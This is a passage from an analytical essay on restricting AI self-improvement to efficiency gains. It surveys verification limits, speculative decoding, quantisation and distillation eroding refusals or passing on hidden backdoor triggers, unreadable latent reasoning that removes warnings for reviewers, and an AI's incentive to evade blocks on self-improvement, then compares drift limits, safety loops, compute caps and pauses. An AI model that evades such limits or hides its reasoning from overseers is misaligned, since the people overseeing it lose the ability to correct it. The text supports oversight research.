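Here *Bₜ* is the cap after *t* rounds. The company would then save money and electricity but get no extra work from the system. Many companies would have little reason to accept this, because they pursue efficiency to do more with the same chips, and Sakana explicitly wants its gains to compound. The cap would also have to cover the company's other systems, or the company could use the freed chips to train a new model that the rule doesn't cover.

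A sufficiently advanced AI might have its own reason to evade the rule, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, infers from this that such an AI would by default look for ways around simple blocks on self-improvement. It concludes that developers should find a way to remove the incentive. Companies already have a similar incentive, so the premise can fail even if the AI complies.

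### What a checker can prove

Moser and colleagues' theorem about automatic certifiers does not apply directly to how much computation a program uses, because that depends on how the program is written as well as on what it computes. An evaluator can run two programs on a fixed list of tasks, stop each one after a set time and count the operations. But no general method can determine how much computation a program will use on every possible input, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever finish.

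Comparing the behaviour of programs poses a similar problem. Suppose a checker could always decide whether two programs give the same outputs. For any program *P*, we could write two other programs that each take a number *n*. The first always outputs 0. The second runs *P* for *n* steps, then outputs 1 if *P* has finished and 0 if it has not. These two programs agree on every *n* exactly when *P* never finishes, so the checker could be used to decide whether *P* finishes, which is impossible in general. An evaluator can prove that two programs differ by finding one input that gives different outputs, but testing more inputs cannot prove that two arbitrary programs always agree.

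A language model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle an evaluator could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try in practice. Gumbau Mezquita argues more generally that the safety of a single fixed, finite system is decidable, but that checking it can take an infeasible amount of computation.

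An evaluator can still make sound but incomplete checks, as a Gödel machine does, and accept only changes that it can prove harmless. A compiler does this when it replaces *x* × 2 with *x* + *x*, which is always equal for whole numbers, and leaves alone any code that its rules do not cover. Moser and colleagues mention restricted "update languages", in which an algorithm can decide the effect of every permitted change, as one possible way to recover guarantees. This approach suits an efficiency rule because an overly cautious evaluator would, at worst, miss some efficiency gains. But the evaluator cannot use proofs of equality to approve a change that alters some answers, such as replacing a model with a smaller one, so it has to rely on tests for those changes.

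Exact preservation would also avoid an undecidability problem. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a broad class of self-modifying systems, no algorithm can decide in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change. The exception is a system whose versions all compute the same function, even if its code keeps changing, because every later version is safe if the original is. This is probably the best theoretical argument for limiting self-modification to efficiency, though none of these authors uses it that way.

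The argument requires exact equality, so it fails whenever *ε* is above zero. It also covers only properties that depend on a system's inputs and outputs. A thousand copies of a hacking program can do more damage than one, although they all compute the same function. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a system whose behaviour has stopped changing is narrow and no longer general. That follows from the paper's definitions, but a system that could already do most jobs could still do them.

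### Ten rounds of savings

Suppose each round saves 20% of the remaining computation and changes 0.5% of the answers. If the evaluator compares each version only with the one before, every round passes.

| Rounds | Computation per answer | Answers from the same chips | Largest share of answers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.25 times | 0.5% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.1 times | 2.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 9.3 times | 5% |
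| 20 | 1.2% | 87 times | 10% |

The last column gives the worst case, in which every round alters different answers. If each round altered answers at random and none changed back, the total after ten rounds would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. At a million answers a day, each round would alter at most 5,000 of them, but ten rounds would alter about 49,000.

Comparing every version with *M*₀ stops this accumulation by keeping the total change within 0.5%, however many rounds there are. But if the first round uses up the whole tolerance, later rounds can adopt only changes that alter no other answers, and the savings may stop at 20%. A total tolerance of 2% would allow four such rounds, reducing the cost to 41% of the original. The ninefold gain in the table came partly from letting the system drift.

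A limit on how many answers change in total does not control which ones change. If questions about drug doses make up 0.5% of the traffic, a version could get all of them wrong and still pass. The evaluator would need a separate tolerance for each important subject, and enough test questions on each to check it.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out. Suppose a version passes 10,000 safety tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. At 95% confidence, the tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a system that handles a million tasks a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

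These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the evaluator checks only one candidate, but an improver can submit many. If 100 candidates each fail on 3 questions in 10,000, about five of them will pass by luck, and the system will adopt one of those. Enlarging the test set does not solve the problem in general. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of systems that pass every test as the test set grows, but at each stage fail on the next question outside it. A real system is unlikely to fail in exactly this way, but the example shows that a perfect record over many rounds does not prove anything about untested inputs.

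*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines what happens when such errors continue indefinitely. In each round, an evaluator has some probability of accepting a harmful change. Over an unlimited number of rounds, harmful changes will keep accumulating unless those probabilities add up to a finite total. A constant 1% does not, because the evaluator would keep accepting about one in every hundred harmful proposals. If the rate starts at 1% and falls with the square of the round number (1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on), the total is about 1.6%. But an evaluator that keeps getting stricter may end up rejecting almost every useful change too.

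Under an efficiency rule, the evaluator does not have to stay reliable forever, because savings run out. If no version can use less than a hundredth of the original computation, and every accepted change has to cut the current version's computation by at least 5%, the system can adopt at most 89 changes. The rule would also have to limit the number of proposals, because the improver could otherwise submit thousands of candidates for each change it adopts, and every submission is another chance for a harmful change to get through.

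## Whether efficiency changes leave behaviour intact

The kind of change an improver proposes determines how much an evaluator has to catch. Some ways of saving computation cannot alter a model's answers, while others replace the model with a different one that gives similar answers. AI systems have already found savings of both kinds.

### Savings that AI systems have found

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs, uses Google's Gemini models to edit them, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes applying it to the computing systems that Google uses to train and run its models.

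One task was scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, which waste capacity when, for example, a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still partly free. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take each new job. After tests on past workloads, Google adopted the formula in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The formula ranks only machines that can already do the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but not make a program give a wrong result.

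Another task was to speed up the matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini. A chip multiplies large matrices in blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the block size, and with it the code ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that this code had accounted for about 5% of it. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a heavily optimised part of transformer models, by 32% in one configuration.

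Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later results but has no new figures for scheduling or Gemini's training time. Google now uses the AlphaEvolve system regularly to design its AI chips. The system also cut by 20% the extra data that one of Google's databases writes to storage. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The model also got better, so that change was a capability gain as well.

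Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve works in a similar way but aims to need fewer attempts. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that the system beat AlphaEvolve's solution to a single puzzle within 150 program evaluations, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. The puzzle is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

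ShinkaEvolve reduces the number of attempts it needs in three ways. When it chooses a program to edit, it favours high-scoring programs that it has not edited often. If a new program is nearly identical to an old one, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful before the system runs it. The system also gives more work to whichever language models have produced the biggest improvements. Each technique helped in separate trials, though the language model's judgement added little to the automatic similarity check. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a rival system that outperformed ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

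Lange and colleagues also applied ShinkaEvolve to AI training. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks and saves computation by routing each token to only a few of them. During training, a penalty discourages the model from overusing the same few. The researchers used ShinkaEvolve to improve this penalty over 30 rounds on a small model, then tried the result on a model with 2.7 billion weights. According to Sakana AI's own summary, *ShinkaEvolve*, the new penalty cut inefficient routing by 5.8% and raised average benchmark performance by 1.7%.

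Of these gains, only AlphaEvolve's clearly fed back into the system that found them, because the faster multiplication code helps train the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each cycle of this feedback takes months. ShinkaEvolve runs on other companies' models, and Lange and colleagues mention self-refinement only as a future direction. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, neither system rewrites its own code, though AlphaEvolve revises its own prompts.

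### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes a language model faster without changing the probability of any answer. A small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, and the large "target" model checks them all in one run. This saves time because, when a model serves one user, most of the time for each token is spent reading the weights from memory, while the chip's arithmetic units are largely idle. The chip can therefore check several tokens in little more time than it takes to produce one.

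Let *p*(*x*) be the target's probability for token *x*, and *q*(*x*) the draft model's. The draft model picks *x* at random according to *q*, and the program accepts it with probability

min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

If the program rejects a guess, it also discards all later guesses. It then draws a replacement for the rejected token, with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)).

Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no". The target model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the draft model gives each 50%. The draft model proposes "yes" half the time, and the program always accepts it. The draft model proposes "no" the other half, and the program accepts 60% of those proposals, so "no" comes out 30% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program rejects "no" and replaces it with "yes", the only word whose probability was too low in the draft model. "Yes"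 therefore comes out 70% of the time, exactly as it would from the target model alone.

The same reasoning works for any vocabulary. The chance that the draft model proposes *y* and the program accepts it is *q*(*y*) × min(1, *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)), which equals min(*p*(*y*), *q*(*y*)). This falls short of *p*(*y*) by max(0, *p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)). The shortfalls for all tokens add up to the total chance of a rejection, and the replacement rule divides that chance among the tokens in proportion to their shortfalls. The program therefore outputs each token *y* with probability *p*(*y*).

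Under the exact rule, a bad draft model can slow the system down but cannot change the probabilities of its outputs. This suits an efficiency-only limit well, because an improver could rewrite the draft model in any way and the target model would still check every token. GPT-5.6 Sol's experiments on its own draft model were changes of this kind if OpenAI uses the exact rule, but many systems do not use it. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a widely used shortcut that draws the replacement from *p* itself. In the example, this shortcut would produce "yes" only 64% of the time.

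In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) used speculative decoding to make a Google language model two to three times as fast. In *Lossless but Not Free*, Chordiya (2026) tried five combinations of models and software on a laptop. The best ran 1.61 times as fast as normal, but three ran slower than normal, either because the draft model was not much faster than the target or because the software checked the guesses one at a time. Chordiya also compared about 9,200 tokens each from speculative and normal decoding and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared.

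Speculative decoding saves time but usually does more arithmetic. In Chordiya's fastest test, the draft model made six guesses per round and the target accepted about 38% of them. Each round therefore produced an average of 3.3 tokens, including the one the target always adds, but the target had to process seven positions. It did about twice as much arithmetic per token as usual, before counting the draft model's work. An evaluator that counted operations would reject this change, so an efficiency rule would have to measure chip time or cost instead. The speedup shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because less of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

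### Faster low-level code

Faster low-level code often does the same arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding. If a chip kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, because each sum rounds down. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101.

Rounding errors in real models are usually tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. Chordiya gave the same text to the same model twice, processing the last few tokens one at a time in the first run and five at once in the second. With one set of software, the scores that determine the tokens' probabilities shifted by up to about 0.1, which was enough to change the top-ranked token where the top two were less than a percentage point apart. One different token can then change the rest of an answer.

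Nobody had modified the model in that test, so an evaluator has to allow for rounding differences as large as those the original system shows. *KernelFoundry* (2026) describes a system in which language models write low-level code, and software checks each version's numerical results against a reference before measuring its speed.

Testing checks code only on the inputs used. After AlphaEvolve's changes to FlashAttention passed tests on random inputs, human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input. Such confirmation is feasible because each piece of low-level code performs a precisely defined mathematical operation.

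The size of the gain depends on how good the code was to begin with. Claude sped up a small training program 52-fold, while AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention by 32%.

### Quantisation and pruning

Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the chip has less data to read for every token. Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least. Both methods change the model's calculations, and developers usually check the result using average benchmark scores.

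A compressed model's average accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. If it gets 60 of 1,000 questions newly wrong and 50 newly right, its accuracy drops by one percentage point, but 11% of its answers have switched. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites research by Dutta and colleagues in which quantisation switched 5 to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. A rule that let only 0.5% of answers change would reject all of those models. The same paper cites tests of 50 quantised models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Answers were most likely to switch on questions where the models' confidence had been low.

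Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a quantised model that still writes well also still refuses harmful requests. The study covered 51 combinations of six models and various storage formats. In nine of them, quality rose, or fell by at most 2 points, while the refusal rate fell by at least 12 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. The quality score below measures how closely a model's text matches reference answers.

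| Model | Method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Someone who looked only at quality might have approved every model in this table. The study also measured truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Each quality measure moved in the same direction as safety in some models and in the opposite direction in others, so none could replace a safety test.

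The damage does not depend on the number of bits alone. AWQ and Q4_K_M are both 4-bit formats, but when an AI judge counted refusals, the rate changed by 57 points with AWQ and by at most 2.7 points with Q4_K_M. Formats with five or more bits also stayed within 3 points.

Kadadekar worked alone. The largest models had about 7 billion weights, so the results may not apply to leading models. AI judges assigned all the labels. A second judge agreed with about 90% of the first one's labels and did not overturn any of the dangerous cases.

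Lower precision can also introduce bias. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that at 3 bits, models gave biased answers to 6 to 21% of the questions they had previously answered without bias.

Pruning is usually more destructive than quantization. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. After one method removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score. With AWQ quantization, the same model kept nearly all of its knowledge score and 87% of its reasoning score. The pruned model uses less computation, but it can no longer do many of the things the original could. Like Kadadekar, von Rad and colleagues found that good performance after compression did not mean that safety, fairness and privacy had survived.

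Compression need not weaken refusals. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested a method that identifies the parts of a model involved in refusing and leaves them alone. On models with 7 to 14 billion weights, it produced refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning for the same computation. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning aimed at removing unsafe behaviour raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Q-realign* (2026) uses quantisation to restore refusals lost through fine-tuning, which takes 40 minutes on one graphics card for a 7-billion-weight model.

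These methods make models safer by changing their behaviour, so some would pass an efficiency rule's safety tests but fail its test for unchanged behaviour. They also show that a developer who wants refusals to survive compression has to aim for that directly.

### Distillation and new architectures

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a "teacher", using either the teacher's text or its probabilities for each token. The student has its own weights and may not act like the teacher on questions outside its training data.

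Distillation can easily make student models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students that had already learned to refuse such requests became more useful after distillation on harmless tasks, but they also complied with harmful requests more often. Training students directly on a teacher's refusals can also make them less safe. This happened in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), even though only 3.1% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. One possible reason is that the students were trained on the refusals but not on the reasoning that led to them.

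Other traits pass to students unintentionally. *Imprinting* (2026) compares students trained on different teachers' correct answers to the same reasoning and knowledge questions. One teacher tended to accept risks of harm to people and the other tended to avoid them, and each student's decisions shifted towards its teacher's tendency. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that students also copy a disproportionate share of their teachers' mistakes.

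One strange example is "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student model trained on these sequences sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although the sequences contained no reference to cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, and other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model.

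It is uncertain how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the LoRA explanation is right, ordinary training that updates all the weights would carry less of this risk.

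*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) finds that some traits pass on more easily than others. Students acquired some of their teachers' benchmark performance from number sequences alone. Some teachers also had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse a request. Students inherited little of this behaviour when trained on the teachers' sequences, but could inherit much more when trained on the teachers' probabilities. An evaluator could easily miss an inherited backdoor, because a random sample of questions is unlikely to contain the trigger.

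Changing a model's architecture makes its behaviour harder to preserve. Von Rad and colleagues tested two 4-billion-parameter models that Nvidia had made from Llama 3.1 8B. Nvidia removed half the layers from one and narrowed the layers of the other, then distilled both from the original in the same way. The model with fewer layers kept 47% of the original's reasoning score, and the one with narrower layers kept 61%. A completely new architecture usually cannot reuse the old weights, so the new model can learn the old one's behaviour only through training.

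### Shorter and less readable reasoning

Reasoning models use much of their computation to write out their working, so shortening the working is an obvious way to save computation. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of doing this. On 400 harmful requests, the original Qwen3-8B responded safely 68.8% of the time, while two versions trained to reason more briefly did so 58.8% and 58.0% of the time. In a separate test of agents, these two versions also completed about 6 percentage points more of the harmful tasks than the original.

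Those two versions scored slightly higher than the original on a multilingual exam and were slightly better at recognising questions they had too little information to answer. A developer who checked only those abilities would have thought the change harmless. Merely telling the model to be concise lowered its rate of safe responses to 63.0%.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a version to keep its safety behaviour while reasoning more briefly. It wrote 19.3% less on reasoning benchmarks, and 65.0% of its responses were safe. The difference from the original could be due to chance, since the test used only 400 requests. On another model, the same method raised the rate of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%, so shorter reasoning does not have to be less safe.

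The study measured only the models' answers, so it does not show whether people could still follow their reasoning. Reasoning that is harder to follow is a separate problem, specific to efficiency changes. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correct answers and penalises it for every token. A sentence such as "this step may need the user's permission" uses tokens and may not improve the score, so training tends to remove it, even though it might have been the only warning a reviewer would get.

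The pursuit of efficiency also creates an incentive to stop reasoning in words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. The internal state from which a model chooses that token might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. A model that passed this state directly to its next step could keep far more information than one that had to put each step into words. Researchers have built experimental models that reason this way, but people cannot read these models' internal states as they read sentences.

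A modified system could meet all four conditions of the efficiency rule even if its reasoning became unreadable. It could still give the same answers, pass the same safety and capability tests, and stay within its computation limit. The rule would also need to require that people, or a separate model they trust, can still use the reasoning to predict and explain what the system does. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this requirement would need its own tests.

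### What exact preservation would leave

Better scheduling, speculative decoding with the exact rule, and carefully checked low-level code leave behaviour unchanged, apart from rounding differences. The other methods do so only within a tolerance, if at all.

| Method | Effect on behaviour | Examples of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Better scheduling | None | 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Speculative decoding | None, with the exact rule | 1.6 to 3 times as fast, but slower in some set-ups |
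| Faster low-level code | Rounding differences | 23 to 32% on optimised code, and up to 52-fold on a small test program |
| Quantisation from 16 to 4 bits | Many answers change, and refusals may collapse | Weights take up a quarter of the memory |
| Shorter reasoning | Refusals may weaken | 19% fewer tokens in the gentlest version tested |
| Pruning half the weights | Large loss of reasoning ability | Up to half the arithmetic, if the chip can skip the missing weights |
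| Distillation from 8 to 4 billion weights | A different model | About half the arithmetic |

Speculative decoding offers the largest exact saving on code that engineers have already optimised, but a company can make most of that saving only once. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold every year, so speculative decoding's two- to threefold speed-up equals roughly one year of progress. OpenAI already has much of that speed-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol's better draft model added only about 15%. Further rewrites of low-level code can add to this until the chips are close to their limits.

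Most of the 2.5-fold yearly growth probably comes from new and retrained models, which would be excluded by a rule requiring that behaviour be preserved exactly. Such a rule would be fairly easy to enforce, but companies would lose most of the savings they now rely on. A looser rule would preserve more of those savings, but it would require tests that can detect when a model has stopped refusing harmful requests even though it writes as well as before.

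## Other limits proposed for self-improvement

An efficiency-only rule limits what kinds of change an AI system may make to itself. Other proposals, most of which let capability grow, limit how much the system's behaviour can change, who takes part in the research, how much computation the research uses, or how soon a new model can join it.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Who would enforce it |
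|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency only | Changes that do more than save computation | Capability research by people, and often the use of freed chips | The developer, or an auditor with access to the models |
| Drift limit | How far behaviour moves from the original | New abilities | The developer's own software |
| Safety gate | Updates that do not improve safety | All other research at the company | The developer |
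| People in the loop | Research without human partners | How capable the results become | The developer |
| Risk threshold | Automation past a certain level | Everything below that level | A regulator |
| Compute cap | Chips for capability research | How efficiently those chips run | An independent auditor |
| Waiting period | Research with the newest model | Research with older models | The developer now, perhaps a government agency later |
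| Agreement not to start | Full recursive self-improvement | Ordinary AI research | The parties to the agreement |

### Limits on drift

A drift limit lets a system get better at its work as long as its behaviour stays close enough to the original. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested one on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model went through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks, split equally among programming problems, school mathematics problems, and questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions.

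After each cycle, software scored how much the model's output had changed in meaning, statistical pattern, structure and vocabulary, with meaning weighted most heavily. The process stopped if the combined score exceeded 0.44. The software also checked for specific faults, such as made-up facts, and estimated the risk that further cycles would undo earlier gains.

Quality rose by 18.3% on programming and 16.8% on mathematics, and the checks found no faults in either. On the misconception questions, quality rose by only 3.8%, and the checks found 170 faults, including 91 fabrications. Average drift on those questions was 0.354, well below the limit and barely above the 0.330 for mathematics. A drift score alone is therefore poor protection against fabrication, because it measures how much answers change, and correcting a mistake can change an answer as much as inventing a fact does.

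At first, quality rose with very little drift, but by the second or third cycle each gain in quality brought considerably more drift. Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles.

The researchers set the 0.44 limit using 18 tasks with three cycles each, which is weak evidence about how much drift is too much in the twentieth cycle. The paper also contradicts itself about the number of calibration tasks, which it gives as six in one place, and about the share of main tasks that settled down within 20 cycles, which it reports as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

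An efficiency-only rule would have forbidden all of these gains, because the better answers differ from the old ones.

### Loops that improve safety

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop meant to make a model safer. Each round has three stages. First, several attack programs try to trick the current model into giving harmful answers, and the successful attacks become training material. Next, a research agent running on GPT-4o tests combinations of attacks and training methods in small runs. Finally, the agent trains full versions with the most promising combinations and adjusts them.

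A fixed gate decides which versions qualify. Let *M*₀ be the original model, *Mₜ* the current one and *M′* a candidate. The candidate passes if

*S*(*M′*) > *S*(*Mₜ*)

*H*(*M′*) ≥ *H*(*M*₀) − *ε*

*I*(*M′*) ≥ *I*(*M*₀) − *ε*

*S* is the share of attacks that a model resists, *H* is the share of harmless requests that it fulfils, *I* is a score for following instructions, and *ε* is a tolerance. The loop adopts the qualifying candidate with the largest safety gain, and stops if no candidate qualifies. Because the gate always compares *H* and *I* with the original model's scores, small losses cannot add up over many rounds.

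The researchers ran the loop on four models. The table shows how often X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, succeeded against them. The loop never trained on this attack. The last column gives accuracy on graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Rounds adopted | Successful attacks | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% → 17.0% | 83.8% → 86.9% |
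| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 100% → 27.7% | 71.2% → 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7% → 37.7% | 87.4% → 88.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 72.2% → 73.7% |

On average, the attacks' success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. The same attacks succeeded 56.7% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of four leading models tested for comparison. This is good evidence that the training taught the models more than how to resist particular tricks.

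Ministral's score fell by 5 points in science and by 3 points on a broad knowledge exam. The gate tested neither, so it could not prevent these losses. The gate also requires only that the total number of successful attacks falls, so a candidate could pass while getting worse at resisting a rare kind of attack.

Zheng and colleagues call the process recursive only in a "bounded, operational sense", because the search procedure and the tests never change. In terms of the two equations for learner and improver, the learner gets safer while the improver stays fixed. Each loop adopted one to three updates, then stopped when no candidate passed in the next round. The fixed procedure and short runs make ReSI easy to control, but they don't restrict anything outside it. A company could use ReSI to repair each new model while other AI systems worked on making the next one more capable.

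### People in the research loop

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), by two researchers at Meta, argues that developers should build AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. Developers would train and test models on how well they help people choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors, much as developers now train models to write code.

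The paper argues that this would be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. It would be faster because people and AI are good at different things and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself unaided, and safer because people could steer the work at every step. The paper includes no experiment that tests either claim, and the first has become harder to defend since Anthropic's agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem that people had chosen.

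Co-improvement does not limit how capable AI becomes. Weston and Foerster expect that, if it succeeds, it will eventually lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself. They hope people will have made better choices along the way.

People can also approve steps they do not understand. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this to a judge deciding bail after a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk" without a clear explanation. Even in this familiar setting, experienced judges tend to defer to such programs. A researcher would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing that an even more capable successor was safe.

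Human review also takes up a larger share of research time as AI gets faster. If a round of research takes nine days of AI work and one day of review, skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. Once the AI work takes only one day, skipping the review saves half. A company therefore has more reason to skip review just as the changes become harder to follow.

### Risk thresholds

Under a threshold, development can continue without added restrictions until it reaches an agreed warning sign. There is no agreed threshold for recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. The institute, an American nonprofit, is working with developers, evaluators and government bodies to define thresholds and decide what should happen when a system crosses one. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article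 in a series for the project, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

The line is hard to draw because the institute expects RSI to build up through many improvements to models, tools and the software that connects agents, rather than through a single breakthrough. Its definition also requires each version to be "meaningfully more capable" than the last. A system that only made itself cheaper to run would fall outside that definition, even if the savings let a company run ten times as many AI researchers.

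At an event in October 2026, Conitzer saw that people had very different ideas of a safe threshold. A working group there tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the participants disagreed because some were imagining a stronger version of today's AI, while others were imagining an AI whose actions people could not understand at all.

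A more concrete scheme appears in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a column on a Chinese business news site. It sorts AI research into five levels:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra rules.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
3. Systems that propose their own hypotheses and change their own structure get limited resources and permissions, and must pass outside tests.
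4. Systems that do most of the research need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full RSI may not go ahead without supervision, and every experiment needs the strictest security and an international evaluation.

Efficiency-directed self-modification would probably belong on the second level, because its goal is fixed. The levels depend on how much AI does by itself, which can be a poor guide to the consequences. A second-level system that halved the cost of training could speed up a company's progress more than a third-level system that tested bad hypotheses.

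### Caps on computation and capability

A regulator could instead limit the computation used for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they use their computation and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then have to move chips from capability research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In one illustration, a company uses 64% of its computation for capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. They consider that delay too short to prevent an AI takeover on its own.

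This cap is almost the reverse of an efficiency-only rule, because it restricts the number of chips but does not limit efficiency. Going from 64% to 15% cuts the computation for capability research by a factor of 4.3. If efficiency kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the remaining chips would do as much work as before after about 19 months. The cap would presumably slow efficiency gains too, so this would take longer, but a fixed percentage would still get weaker over time. However, an auditor can measure chip use without deciding what kind of change an AI has made.

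OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on the models themselves, based on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and other measurements. Companies would agree not to train models that predict text better than a certain level until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other limits. They argue that companies could game the measure, that it is hard to compare between companies, and that it misses progress outside pre-training. A company whose model had reached the limit could also keep making that model cheaper and run more copies of it.

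### Delays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower gains in capability so that work on reducing risks can keep up. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on RSI and describes steps that Anthropic has taken on its own.

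One step is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training the company's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

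Lifland (2026) gives a very different assessment for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the group's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them when training starts. Amodei may still be right that six weeks matter commercially, because customers compare released models.

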